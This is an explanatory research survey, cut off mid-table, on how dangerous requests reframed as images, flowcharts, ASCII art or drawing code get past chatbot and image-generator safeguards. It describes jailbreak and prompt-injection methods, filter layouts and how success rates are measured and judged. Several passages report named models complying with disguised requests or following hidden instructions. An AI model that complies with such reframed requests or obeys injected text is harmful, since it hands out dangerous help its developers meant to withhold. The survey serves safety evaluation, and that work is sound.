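# Dangerous technical requests reframed as drawings or diagrams, and how often this gets past AI safeguards

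## What it means to turn a dangerous request into a picture

An AI chatbot that refuses a dangerous written request, such as one for instructions to make a weapon, will sometimes comply when the request arrives as a picture, or when the user asks for the answer as a picture. Both are jailbreaks, which are inputs worded or formatted so that a model gives help its developers trained it to refuse. The user still wants the same help and has changed only the modality, which is the form the information takes, such as text, image or sound.

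Whether something counts as a jailbreak depends on a comparison with the plain request. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, an early study of the subject, express the condition as an inequality, which in simplified form reads:

P(useful answer | reframed request) > P(useful answer | plain request)

An answer is "useful" if it serves the purpose of the original request. A success rate for pictures is hard to interpret without the rate for the same requests in words, because the model might have answered those anyway.

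For a harmless example, suppose a bakery runs a chatbot and forbids it to share the lemon cake recipe. When a customer types "How do you make the lemon cake?", the chatbot refuses.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model learns from a huge amount of text, some of it dangerous, so it may learn things its developer does not want it to pass on. Developers can try to remove the dangerous text before training. *Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites early evidence that this works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Where it works, rewording a request or turning it into a drawing should gain little, because the model has little to reveal. But the datasets are so large that developers can hardly be sure they have found all the dangerous text.

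Most developers therefore also rely on safety training, which comes after the main training run and teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training moves the model towards the answers they rated well. Developers also write attacks and train the model to refuse them. Both methods teach by example, so if nearly all the examples are typed text, the model may not refuse a photograph of the same words. Researchers have to test whether it does.

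Filters are separate programs that screen requests or answers and can block them. The bakery might use one filter to catch questions about the recipe and another to catch answers containing anything that looks like a list of ingredients. The filter on answers has an advantage here because it works the same way however the customer asked.

Clare and colleagues call the combination of such layers defence-in-depth. Every layer misses some attacks, which the other layers are meant to catch. Sometimes an attack gets past all of them. In developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection succeeded about half the time.

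### Where the safeguards sit once pictures are involved

A vision-language model reads images and text and answers in text. In the usual construction, as Gong and colleagues describe it, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a connector converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. The language model is typically an existing one that has already had safety training, but in the open models that Gong and colleagues studied, nobody had safety-trained the assembled system. Newer models join the parts in several ways but still attach a separately trained encoder to a language model, according to *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026).

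In picture input, all or part of the dangerous request reaches the model as an image, which a filter for typed text cannot screen. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for the company's first widely available chatbot model that could read images, describes one fix, in which software extracts any words from the image and the ordinary text filter scores them. This works for a photographed note but not for a picture that conveys its meaning without words. For those pictures, OpenAI relied on more safety training, using examples in which a picture replaced a key word of the request. The filter on answers needs no such fix because a vision-language model still answers in text.

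An image generator produces a picture from a written request, so the difficulty lies in the output rather than the input. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system in which one filter screens the written request and another screens the finished picture. The user receives the picture only if both filters accept. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a fuller version, in which a language model checks the request before it reaches the generator. A separate monitoring model examines all the input text and images, then examines the result before the user sees it.

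OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes safety training that teaches the model, in "thinking" mode, to turn a request that violates policy into a safe picture instead of drawing what the user asked for.

### The forms a reframed request can take

People can try to get around the bakery's rule in at least six ways. The last column lists what a safeguard would have to interpret to detect each one.

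| Form | The cake request in that form | What a safeguard must interpret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words shown as an image | A photograph of a note asking for the recipe | Writing inside a picture |
| Flowchart | Boxes and arrows for the stages of baking the cake, with a request to explain them | Labels and the order the arrows give them |
| Scene that implies a concept | A photograph of the cake, with the typed question "How is this made?" | The picture and the question together |
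| Picture output | A typed request for an illustrated recipe poster | The finished picture |
| Drawing made of text characters | The word "cake" drawn with rows of keyboard symbols | The shape the symbols make |
| Drawing made of code | A typed request for drawing code that produces a labelled diagram of the recipe | Code, including its labels and coordinates |

The top three rows are all picture input. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) lists the channels through which an image can carry harmful intent: embedded text, spatial layout, what the image depicts, and its relationship to the accompanying question. A photographed note uses embedded text, and a flowchart adds layout. A scene depends on what the picture depicts and on the question beside it, so inspecting the picture alone can't settle whether the pairing is a problem. For example, a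 photograph of the lemon cake next to "What should I charge for this?" breaks no rule. Chen and colleagues point out that the same image can be closely related to one question and unrelated to another.

Scenes are also harder for a model to interpret. Azulay and colleagues tested pictures and visual puzzles from which a model had to infer the forbidden concept, with no harmful word visible. A model that cannot work out what is meant will give no dangerous help, but that incompetence should not count as safety. A model can therefore become easier to attack in this way as it gets better at understanding pictures.

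In picture output, the user asks for the answer as an image, such as a poster, a page of a manual or a labelled diagram. The request may be ordinary typed text. The generator can supply the content as well as draw it. Ying and colleagues' definition covers harmful text that the generator composes, but not text it copies from the request. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 for this ability by adapting its existing biology and cybersecurity tests. It told the generator to draw an image containing its working and a final answer, then graded only the answer. Neither version of the generator reached the level that OpenAI classes as High capability, but the company applied its biological safeguards to every input and output as a precaution.

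A single request can be of both kinds, because some generators accept a picture and return an altered one. For example, a customer could upload a half-finished recipe card and ask the generator to complete it.

Drawings made of text characters, known as ASCII art, are harder to classify because the software receives text but a person sees a picture. According to *ASCIIBench* (2025), the characters serve as visual marks and lose their meaning as words. A filter that searches for the word "cake" will not find it in a cake drawn with slashes, or in the word spelled in giant letters built from asterisks.

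The model may not find it either. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) tested whether language models could read random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits drawn in this style, once as text and once as an image. No model read any string completely in either version. This does not show that character drawings never get through, because random strings are harder to read than familiar words, which a reader can guess after making out most of the letters. The result also dates from April 2026, before the current generation of models.

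Models handle drawing code far better. A common format is SVG, which *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes as specifying a flat image through explicit paths, shapes and coordinates. The language model writes the code and another program turns it into a picture. For mathematical diagrams, *Math-Vision Diagrams* (2026) found that the best code-writing models beat direct image generation on structural precision. The rate at which the code produced a picture ranged from 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 93% for DeepSeek R1.

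For safeguards, a drawing written as code falls between a text answer and an image made of pixels. A language model produces it, so that model's safety training applies. Labels normally appear in the code as readable words that a text filter can check, but the arrangement of the parts appears only as coordinates.

### Harm in what a picture shows and harm in what it enables

Suppose the bakery also runs an image generator, and protects its recipe with a filter that blocks pictures of the lemon cake. The filter will block a picture of the finished cake, even though it doesn't reveal the recipe, but it will allow an image of a card listing the ingredients and oven temperature, because the image doesn't show a cake.

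Research on image generators has mostly concerned the counterpart of the cake photograph: pornography, graphic violence, hateful imagery. In those cases the harm lies in what the picture depicts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, use the term functional visual harm for the risk that comes from what a picture enables. They divide it by the job the picture does:

- helping someone understand, plan or carry out a harmful action;
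- fabricating evidence, credentials or records;
- simulating a digital interface in order to deceive;
- borrowing the look of an official or professional authority;
- packaging harmful content to persuade a particular audience.

Dangerous technical requests belong mainly to the first kind, though a single picture can belong to several. One example from Zhu and colleagues is a cheerful cartoon poster of unsafe medication advice, which both instructs and persuades. The eleven image generators they tested rarely refused requests of these kinds.

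Ying and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling an attack depictive if it produces an objectionable scene and inscriptive if it produces harmful writing in an otherwise ordinary scene. Their inscriptive category is narrower because it covers only writing. A wiring diagram with hardly any text could still enable harm through its arrows and connections, and a program that extracted only the words would miss most of that.

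The way OpenAI organises its safeguards also reflects this distinction. The published test results for Images 2.5 cover sexual, hateful and violent images and several other categories, including wrongdoing. For biological risk, OpenAI has a separate policy written specifically for images. This makes sense because a picture that teaches someone to do something dangerous may look no different from a textbook page, so a person or program has to read it and know enough to judge it.

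### From screenshots to readable posters

The early work was about typed text. When OpenAI prepared its image-reading model for release in September 2023, it converted known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether image input reopened problems it had already addressed in text. An early version of the model complied with a screenshot that the launch version refused. OpenAI reported that the model and its added refusal system together refused 100% of a set of screenshots containing requests that the model should refuse. After training with pictures in place of words, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. These refusal rates are high, but they come from the company's internal tests, and performance on old text requests converted into images is weak evidence of how the model would handle pictures that an attacker designs to get past its safeguards.

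Open models were much more vulnerable. Two months later, *FigStep* reported that requests typed into images succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six of them. Azulay and colleagues cite later evaluations in which such attacks had become less effective against leading models. Much of the newer research on picture input uses flowcharts, composite images and implied scenes instead of typed text.

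Early image generators produced garbled lettering, so a dangerous manual drawn by one was unreadable and posed little danger. Ying and colleagues attribute the garbling mainly to a mismatch between the way the models process language, in fragments of words, and the exact placement that legible letters require. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation directly into its GPT-4o chatbot model, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) listed "reliably incorporating text into images" among the new abilities. ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, could render dense text and, in its thinking mode, search the web for material before drawing. By then, according to Ying and colleagues, the leading generators could produce whole paragraphs of readable text.

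Use has also grown. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published in November, reports 4 billion images a week across the company's products. Research on the output route is newer than the tools. Ying and colleagues described the inscriptive jailbreak in April 2026, and *FVH-Bench* appeared that October.

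## How studies decide whether an attempt succeeded

Studies usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of dangerous requests for which they count the attempt as successful. Five tries at the same request count as one request. The rate depends heavily on what the researchers accept as a success.

Suppose a researcher sends the bakery's chatbot 100 pictures, each a request for a different secret recipe. The chatbot refuses 30 of them. It misunderstands 20, for example by describing the cake in the photograph. It answers 25 in part, perhaps listing the ingredients without the quantities, and gives the full recipe for the other 25.

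| What counts as a success | Requests that count | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anything except a refusal | 20 + 25 + 25 | 70% |
| At least a partial answer | 25 + 25 | 50% |
| Only a full answer | 25 | 25% |

Azulay and colleagues grade answers on a scale with these four outcomes and count only full answers as successes, so they would report 25%. Several earlier studies of text jailbreaks used keyword matching, which counts an answer as a success unless it contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot help with that", so they would report 70%.

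The gap can be much wider with real models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight text jailbreaks against three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. One attack, which translates the request into less widely spoken languages, had a success rate of 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% when a language model checked how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read the final answers from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 just translated the request back into English.

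Researchers can easily make the same mistake with picture input. In early trials by Azulay and colleagues, models often described the image literally instead of doing the task. Keyword matching would count every such description as a successful jailbreak.

### Discounting answers that are no use

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a translation attack on GPT-4 with a published success rate of 43%. The original paper showed the opening of an answer that appeared to give weapon instructions, but when Souly and colleagues looked at full answers, most were empty or incoherent. They built a benchmark to deal with this problem, described in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*.

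In StrongREJECT, a language model reads the request and the answer. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, then marks it from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is. After rescaling both marks to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always scores 0. An answer that isn't a refusal also scores 0 if it gets the lowest mark on both scales. If a recipe from the bakery's chatbot gets 4 for specificity (0.75 after rescaling) and 3 for convincingness (0.5), it scores the average, 0.625.

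Researchers can report the average score or turn each score into a yes or no. Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success. The cutoff can matter a lot. If every answer scored 0.6, the success rate would be 100% with a cutoff of 0.5 and zero with a cutoff of 0.7.

To test StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers to jailbroken requests and used the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated the human ratings by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. Keyword matching also ranked the attacks poorly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The two versions of StrongREJECT reached 0.85 and 0.90.

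Many jailbreaks produce empty answers. Souly and colleagues suspected that the attacks themselves make models less capable, and they tested 37 attacks in two experiments. The first used Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered the plain requests. The attacks that most often got safety-trained models to comply tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. In the second experiment, those attacks also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on 171 harmless exam questions.

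This is a reason to expect somewhat worse answers when a request arrives as a visual puzzle, because the model has to solve the puzzle as well as answer the request. But these experiments used only text, and Souly and colleagues say it is unclear whether their benchmark suits models that handle more than text.

Another limit of StrongREJECT, for both text and pictures, is that an answer can be rated convincing without being correct. A lemon cake recipe with precise quantities but the wrong oven temperature could get the top score.

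### What repeated tries add

Many studies use best-of-K, a scoring rule that counts a request as successful if any of K attempts succeeds. Suppose every request has the same chance p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all K tries fail is (1−p)^K, so the expected success rate is:

1 − (1−p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works on 1% of tries. If it is tried 90 times and one success is enough, its success rate rises to about 60%, although the attack itself is no better.

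In practice some requests are easier to get through than others, and this changes the effect of repetition. Take an attack that succeeds on 20% of single tries on average, and allow it five tries:

| How the chances are spread | One try | Best of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every request has a 20% chance | 20% | 67% |
| Half have a 40% chance, half have none | 20% | 46% |
| One in five always succeeds, the rest never do | 20% | 20% |

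Repetition adds nothing in the bottom row, because a request that fails once will fail every time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the cases in between by giving each request its own unknown chance of success. These chances are drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters α and β, the expected best-of-K rate is 1 − B(α, β+K)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. For α = 1 and β = 4, the average chance is again 20%, and the expected best-of-5 rate is 56%.

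For a given average success rate, the best-of-K rate is highest when every request has the same chance of success. Putting a study's single-try rate into the simple formula, which assumes equal chances, therefore tends to overestimate what more tries would achieve. The results that Azulay and colleagues published in May 2026 fit this. One of their picture attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15.1% of requests with one try. The formula predicts 56% with five tries, but they measured 40.9%. For GPT-5.2, the single-try rate was 3.8%, and the five-try rate was 8.2% rather than the predicted 18%. When they tested Gemini 3 Flash with Gong and colleagues' older method, which involves typing the request into an image, the rate was 10.1% with one try and still 10.1% with five.

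The formula assumes that tries are independent, so it does not apply to an adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises attempts based on the target's responses. Ying and colleagues' attack on image generators is adaptive. Against Google's Nano Banana Pro, in April 2026, it succeeded on 52% of requests without revision and 68% with up to two rounds of revision.

Best-of-K measures whether an attack can work at all, which makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success and can recognise it. Someone who receives five different diagrams and can't tell which one is right is worse off. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead measures how reliable an attack is, by counting a request as a success only if every try succeeds. If each try has chance p of succeeding, the rate is p^K, which falls as K grows. An attack with a 20% chance on every request would score 0.03% with five tries.

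Plain requests also succeed more often when they are repeated. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 dangerous requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording. With one answer per request, none succeeded under any of the three scoring methods. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model. A manual check, which they describe as informal, gave a rate of about 42%.

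*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different set of 160 requests. Asking Llama 2 each plain request 50 times, on a setting that makes its answers unusually varied, gave a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of that model had reached 88%, according to a different judge. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these numbers are a poor guide to current models, but they show why a study that allows five tries with a picture should also allow five with the plain request. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the picture.

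### How reliable the judges are

Most studies use a judge model to score whether another model's answer is harmful or useful, because people take a long time to read thousands of answers. Researchers have checked the judges in picture studies in several ways, and the resulting percentages and correlations do not measure the same thing.

Azulay and colleagues had three models judge each answer and used the majority verdict or, if there was none, the lowest grade. The judges were unanimous in 84.3% of 3,975 runs. Of the disagreements, 35.4% were between misunderstanding and full compliance, the most common kind, and only 3.8% were between refusal and full compliance. Both kinds affect whether an attempt counts as a success. In 332 runs, or about 8% of the total, the judges disagreed and at least one chose full compliance. These figures don't measure whether the judges were right.

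Ying and colleagues compared their judge with people. GPT-4o first read out the text in each generated picture, then decided whether that text was both relevant to the request and harmful. On a random subset of pictures, whose size they do not state, its verdict matched the majority of three volunteers 92.5% of the time. They also report a kappa of 0.85. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

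The two reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.925 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.85. The agreement is good, but the question was fairly easy because neither the judge nor the volunteers had to decide whether the text was correct or complete. The judge also received only the extracted text, without any arrows or layout.

Zhu and colleagues used scales from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no, and averaged the scores of three judge models. On 300 pictures, these averages had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with the average scores of three people. A rank correlation measures only order, so a judge that always scored one point too high could still have a perfect correlation of 1. The researchers therefore also measured the average error, which was 0.20 to 0.35 points. They chose the 300 pictures to cover the whole range of scores, and caution that the correlations may not hold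 for the benchmark's natural mix, in which most pictures scored high.

Errors of that size matter most near a cutoff. One of the scales rates how fully a picture shows the harmful content requested, and Zhu and colleagues report the share of pictures scoring above 4. Pictures from ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite averaged 4.37, but only 38% scored above 4. Many of the others must have scored very close to 4 to produce that average, so a cutoff of "4 or more" would probably have given a far higher share.

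The most worrying evidence about judges comes from text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, all from four open models. People judged only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and combining them did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong, which is a reason for caution about any panel of models.

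This seems to contradict the good results Souly and colleagues reported for StrongREJECT, but much of the difference probably comes from which answers people rated. Souly and colleagues used all kinds of answers, including obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. The later audit used only answers that one judge had already flagged, so it left out the easy refusals and kept the answers that judge had wrongly flagged. If truly harmful answers are rare, a judge can be accurate across all answers and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags.

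Best-of-K makes the judge's mistakes a bigger problem, because every extra try is another chance for one. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers, the reported success rate will be about 10% with five tries and 64% with fifty, assuming the mistakes are independent. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that made the most tries appeared to be the most successful, but it had the lowest success rate after the researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

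The picture studies are probably more reliable than this. Even if every disagreement in the check by Ying and colleagues had been a false success, about 85% of the successes would still have been genuine by their own criteria. Five tries also give far fewer chances for a false success than the thousands that some text attacks use.

### Whether rates from different studies can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates makes sense only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each study measures its quantity accurately. They illustrate the first condition with an example from medicine. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that would not show the new drug was better.

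Jailbreak studies sometimes compare the success rates of methods that had different numbers of tries per request. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, researchers reported 89% for their own method, which had 392 tries per request, and 31% for a rival, which had one. A method with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

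The three picture studies differ in nearly every respect that matters:

| | Azulay and colleagues | Ying and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the model produces | Text | A picture | A picture |
| Requests | From one text benchmark | 150, from two text benchmarks | 669, written for image generators |
| What counts | A clear, useful answer | Relevant and harmful text in the picture | A score above 4 out of 5 |
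| Tries | Best of five | Up to two rounds of revision | One picture per request |
| Judge | Majority of three models | GPT-4o | Average of three models |

The studies also divide by different totals. Zhu and colleagues exclude refusals and calculate their rate from the pictures produced. If a generator refused 50 of 100 requests and drew harmful pictures for the other 50, its rate would be 100% by that method but 50% as a share of all requests. Ranking these studies' attacks, or the models they tested, by their headline rates would be a mistake.

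Accurate measurement is a problem even when the rules match. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report:

recall × α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still make one look clearly worse. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks succeed 50% of the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first, the judge catches 76% of real successes (its recall) and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes (its false positive rate), so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The same could happen when comparing pictures with words, if a judge makes different mistakes about the answers each tends to produce.

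The test requests vary in quality. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests, which models had answered between 31% and 52% of the time without a jailbreak. Some were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Souly and colleagues found similar faults in both of the text benchmarks that Ying and colleagues later drew on, including a question about a drug that is legal in many places. Answering such a question isn't a safety failure, but it still raises the measured success rate.

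Small sets of requests add random error. Souly and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, the average score on their 313 requests would be within about 5 percentage points of its true value, with 90% confidence. By the same calculation, the margin for 50 requests is about 12 points. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests, as did Ying and colleagues for one of their two benchmarks, so differences of a few points between models or attacks on those sets mean very little.

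Even within one study, the number of tries can change which attack succeeds more often. Nguyen and colleagues first tested two attacks on Vicuna under different limits. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 answers, and one that wraps the request in a story succeeded 32% of the time with a single answer. When each was given at most five answers, the rewording attack fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. The lower limit also left the rewording attack with fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

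Some researchers recommend testing the plain request with the same settings and number of tries as the attack, and reporting how the success rate changes with more tries. Studies that compare pictures with words also need to check the judge's decisions against human decisions, separately for pictures and for words.

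## Controlled comparisons of the same request in words and in a picture

To find out what a picture adds to a jailbreak, researchers send models the same dangerous requests in words and in pictures, keeping everything else as similar as they can. The results depend heavily on the model and the kind of picture. Pictures sometimes get dangerous answers far more often than words do, and sometimes far less often. In the broadest comparison, by Azulay and colleagues, the two formats get dangerous answers almost equally often.

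### The same words, typed or shown as an image

The simplest comparison puts the exact words of the request into an image, in plain lettering. Derner and Batistič did this in *Beyond Words* (2025) with three models and seven languages. They drew three samples of 140 requests from a public set, machine-translated them, and sent each one once as text and once as an image. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful or inappropriate, a looser standard than whether they were useful.

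The image version had the higher success rate in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and language, but the size of the difference varied a lot. These are the rates for two of the languages, with text first and the image second:

| Model (tested June 2025) | English | Slovenian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% → 5% | 2% → 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11% → 4% | 5% → 22% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 2% → 3% | 9% → 29% |

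In English, the three models averaged about 5% for text and 4% for images, so images had no advantage. Most of the large increases from text to images were in Slovenian, Czech and Valencian. Derner and Batistič attribute this to how little of the training data is in those languages. That can't fully explain the increases, because GPT-4.1 mini also went from 2% to 19% in German. Translation errors probably don't explain them either, since the text and the image contained the same errors.

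Other comparisons in English also found little benefit from plain lettering. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, and 3% succeeded as text and 6% as images. In 2023, Gong and colleagues tried 50 questions on three open models, with five tries each. The questions succeeded 32%, 18% and 10% of the time when typed, and 0%, 26% and 4% when shown in an image.

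*FigStep* succeeded an average of 82.5% of the time on the six models, compared with 44.8% when the same 500 questions were typed plainly. But the method changes the wording of the request as well as the format. To separate the two, Gong and colleagues typed all of FigStep's words as ordinary text, which succeeded 60%, 30% and 0% of the time on the three models. Moving the dangerous part into an image raised those rates to 92%, 90% and 82%. The image made a large difference, but only in combination with FigStep's wording.

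CogVLM's jump from 0% to 82% exaggerates the effect on safety, because the model handled any request without an image poorly and often replied that the image did not contain the information.

Requests in text can still succeed more often than requests in images after thousands of tries. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent thousands of random variations of each of 159 requests to the leading models of the time. With 7,200 tries per request, they succeeded against GPT-4o on 87% of requests in text and 56% in images. Images were less successful than text on every model they tested both ways, though some of the gap may be because they varied text and images differently. They also sent each unaltered request 500 times. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no request in an image succeeded, while the figures they report for text imply a rate of about 19%.

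Prompt injection, a related attack, also tends to succeed more often in text than in images. An attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for someone else, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them. On one test in *Render Before Reading* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 98.2% of hidden instructions in text but 55.4% when the researchers converted the text to images. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) compared six models and found that all of them followed two kinds of hidden instruction less often in images than in text. But on a third kind, a Qwen model followed most of the instructions in images.

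Prompt injection experiments measure whether a model follows instructions, not whether it refuses to share dangerous knowledge. Still, if models are less likely to act on words in an image, some picture jailbreaks will fail for reasons unrelated to safety training.

### The effect of attaching any image at all

Putting a typed request into a picture moves the words and also gives the model an image to process. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) isolated the second change in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* by leaving the request as typed text and attaching a blank white image.

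They tested 17 open models, five of them with their reasoning mode both off and on, which made 22 settings. In each setting they measured H, the share of 655 harmful requests that the model refused, and F, the share it refused of 1,319 harmless requests that merely sound risky. From these they calculated a refusal threshold:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model with a lower threshold refuses more requests, whether or not they are harmful.

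The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of harmful requests without the image and 29.3% with it, while Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's refusal rate rose from 71.0% to 89.2%. An ordinary photograph had much the same effect as a blank image in most settings. The newest Qwen model in the test, Qwen3.8-27B, showed no clear shift with the blank image.

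A study that compares typed text with pictures could therefore find a difference, in either direction, caused only by the presence of an image and not by its content. Researchers can check for this by adding a third version that pairs the typed request with an unrelated image. Azulay and colleagues attached no image to their text versions, so their results combine the effect of having an image with the effect of what it contains. The blank-image study covered only open models, so it doesn't show how large the effect of having an image would be on Claude, GPT or Gemini.

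### Disguised requests in text and in pictures

Azulay and colleagues studied requests in disguise, where the model has to work out what the user wants before it can answer or refuse. Their requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of dangerous requests. They used four disguises:

- **Coded message:** the request in code, together with the key.
- **Swapped object:** a scene in which an everyday object replaces the forbidden one.
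- **Swapped word:** a book cover, poster or sign on which a harmless word replaces the revealing one.
- **Riddles:** analogy puzzles whose solutions supply the missing concepts.

Each disguise also had a text version. The two swaps shared one, which used sentences with a word replaced. The table gives best-of-five success rates, text first and picture second.

| Model | Coded message | Swapped object | Swapped word | Riddles |
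| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% → 40.9% | 8.1% → 4.1% | 8.1% → 12.9% | 39.6% → 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 8.2% | 16.9% → 11.5% | 16.9% → 14.4% | 24.5% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% → 97.5% | 58.8% → 52.0% | 58.8% → 32.8% | 67.9% → 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% → 14.5% | 19.0% → 45.6% | 19.0% → 48.6% | Picture only: 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% → 86.2% | 29.5% → 35.6% | 29.5% → 51.5% | 51.6% → 29.6% |
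| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% → 87.4% | 39.0% → 41.1% | 39.0% → 58.1% | 62.3% → 38.4% |

From these results, published in May 2026, the researchers conclude that there is a "cross-modality alignment gap", meaning that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to the same intent in pictures. If that gap were general and success rates reflected it, pictures would usually have the higher rate. They do in 11 of the 23 pairs, and text does in the other 12. Averaged over all the pairs, pictures lead by less than half a percentage point. Text has the higher rate for riddles on every model with a rate for both formats. Without the riddles, pictures lead in 11 of 18 pairs and by 6 points on average.

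Many of the leads are too small to mean much. GPT-5.2's increase on coded messages, for example, is from 9 successful requests to 13, which could easily be luck. Claude Haiku 4.5's increase on the same test, from 17 to 65 out of 159, is hard to put down to chance. It is the largest picture lead in the table, and the researchers used it as the example in their abstract. Among differences of more than 10 points, pictures lead in five pairs and text leads in six.

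Some models can be much weaker against particular pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more than twice as likely to fail on both swaps when they came as pictures rather than text, and both Qwen models did clearly worse on swapped words in pictures. But the weakness doesn't seem to extend even to a closely related model. On swapped words, Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate rose from 19.0% in text to 48.6% in pictures, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 58.8% to 32.8%.

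How closely the text matches the picture also varies. The coded messages are the best match, because both versions contain the same words and the same kind of key. The swaps are a looser match, since a photograph of a scene and a few sentences about it give a model different clues. The researchers also describe their scoring inconsistently. In the main text they count only full answers as successes, but in an appendix on the swapped-word test they say they also count partial ones. If they did so for the pictures but not for the text, the picture rates in that column are somewhat too high.

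The number of tries also affected whether text or pictures succeeded more often. With one try, text averaged 26%, compared with 22% for pictures with swapped objects and 21% for those with swapped words. With five tries, text rose only to 29%, while pictures rose to 32% with swapped objects and 36% with swapped words. My best guess is that the pictures are ambiguous, so a model may interpret the same one differently each time, but the study did not test this.

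For the riddles, each request had several candidate puzzles, and the researchers counted the request as a success if any combination of them worked. This rule was the same for text and pictures, but it allowed more than five tries for some requests, so the riddle column is not comparable with the other three.

Few of the requests concern the most dangerous technical knowledge. Judging by the percentages, the swapped-word test included only about 16 chemical and biological requests per model, so one answer changes a rate by about 6 points. None of these requests succeeded against GPT-5.2 in either format. The success rate rose from 12% in text to 25% in pictures for Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell from 35% to 13% for Gemini 3 Flash. It rose for both Qwen models, from 41% to 56% for one and from 18% to 40% for the other.

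### Refusals and misunderstandings

Success rates do not show whether an attack failed because the model refused the request or because it misunderstood it. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that take text, images and sound, warns that misunderstandings can give a model an unfairly good safety score.

Azulay and colleagues broke down the answers by outcome. The table below gives four of their comparisons, leaving out partial answers. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows full answers as a share of all answers in which the model understood the task.

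| Model and disguise | Format | Refused | Misunderstood | Full answer | Full answer, if understood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, coded message | Text | 95.2% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 4% |
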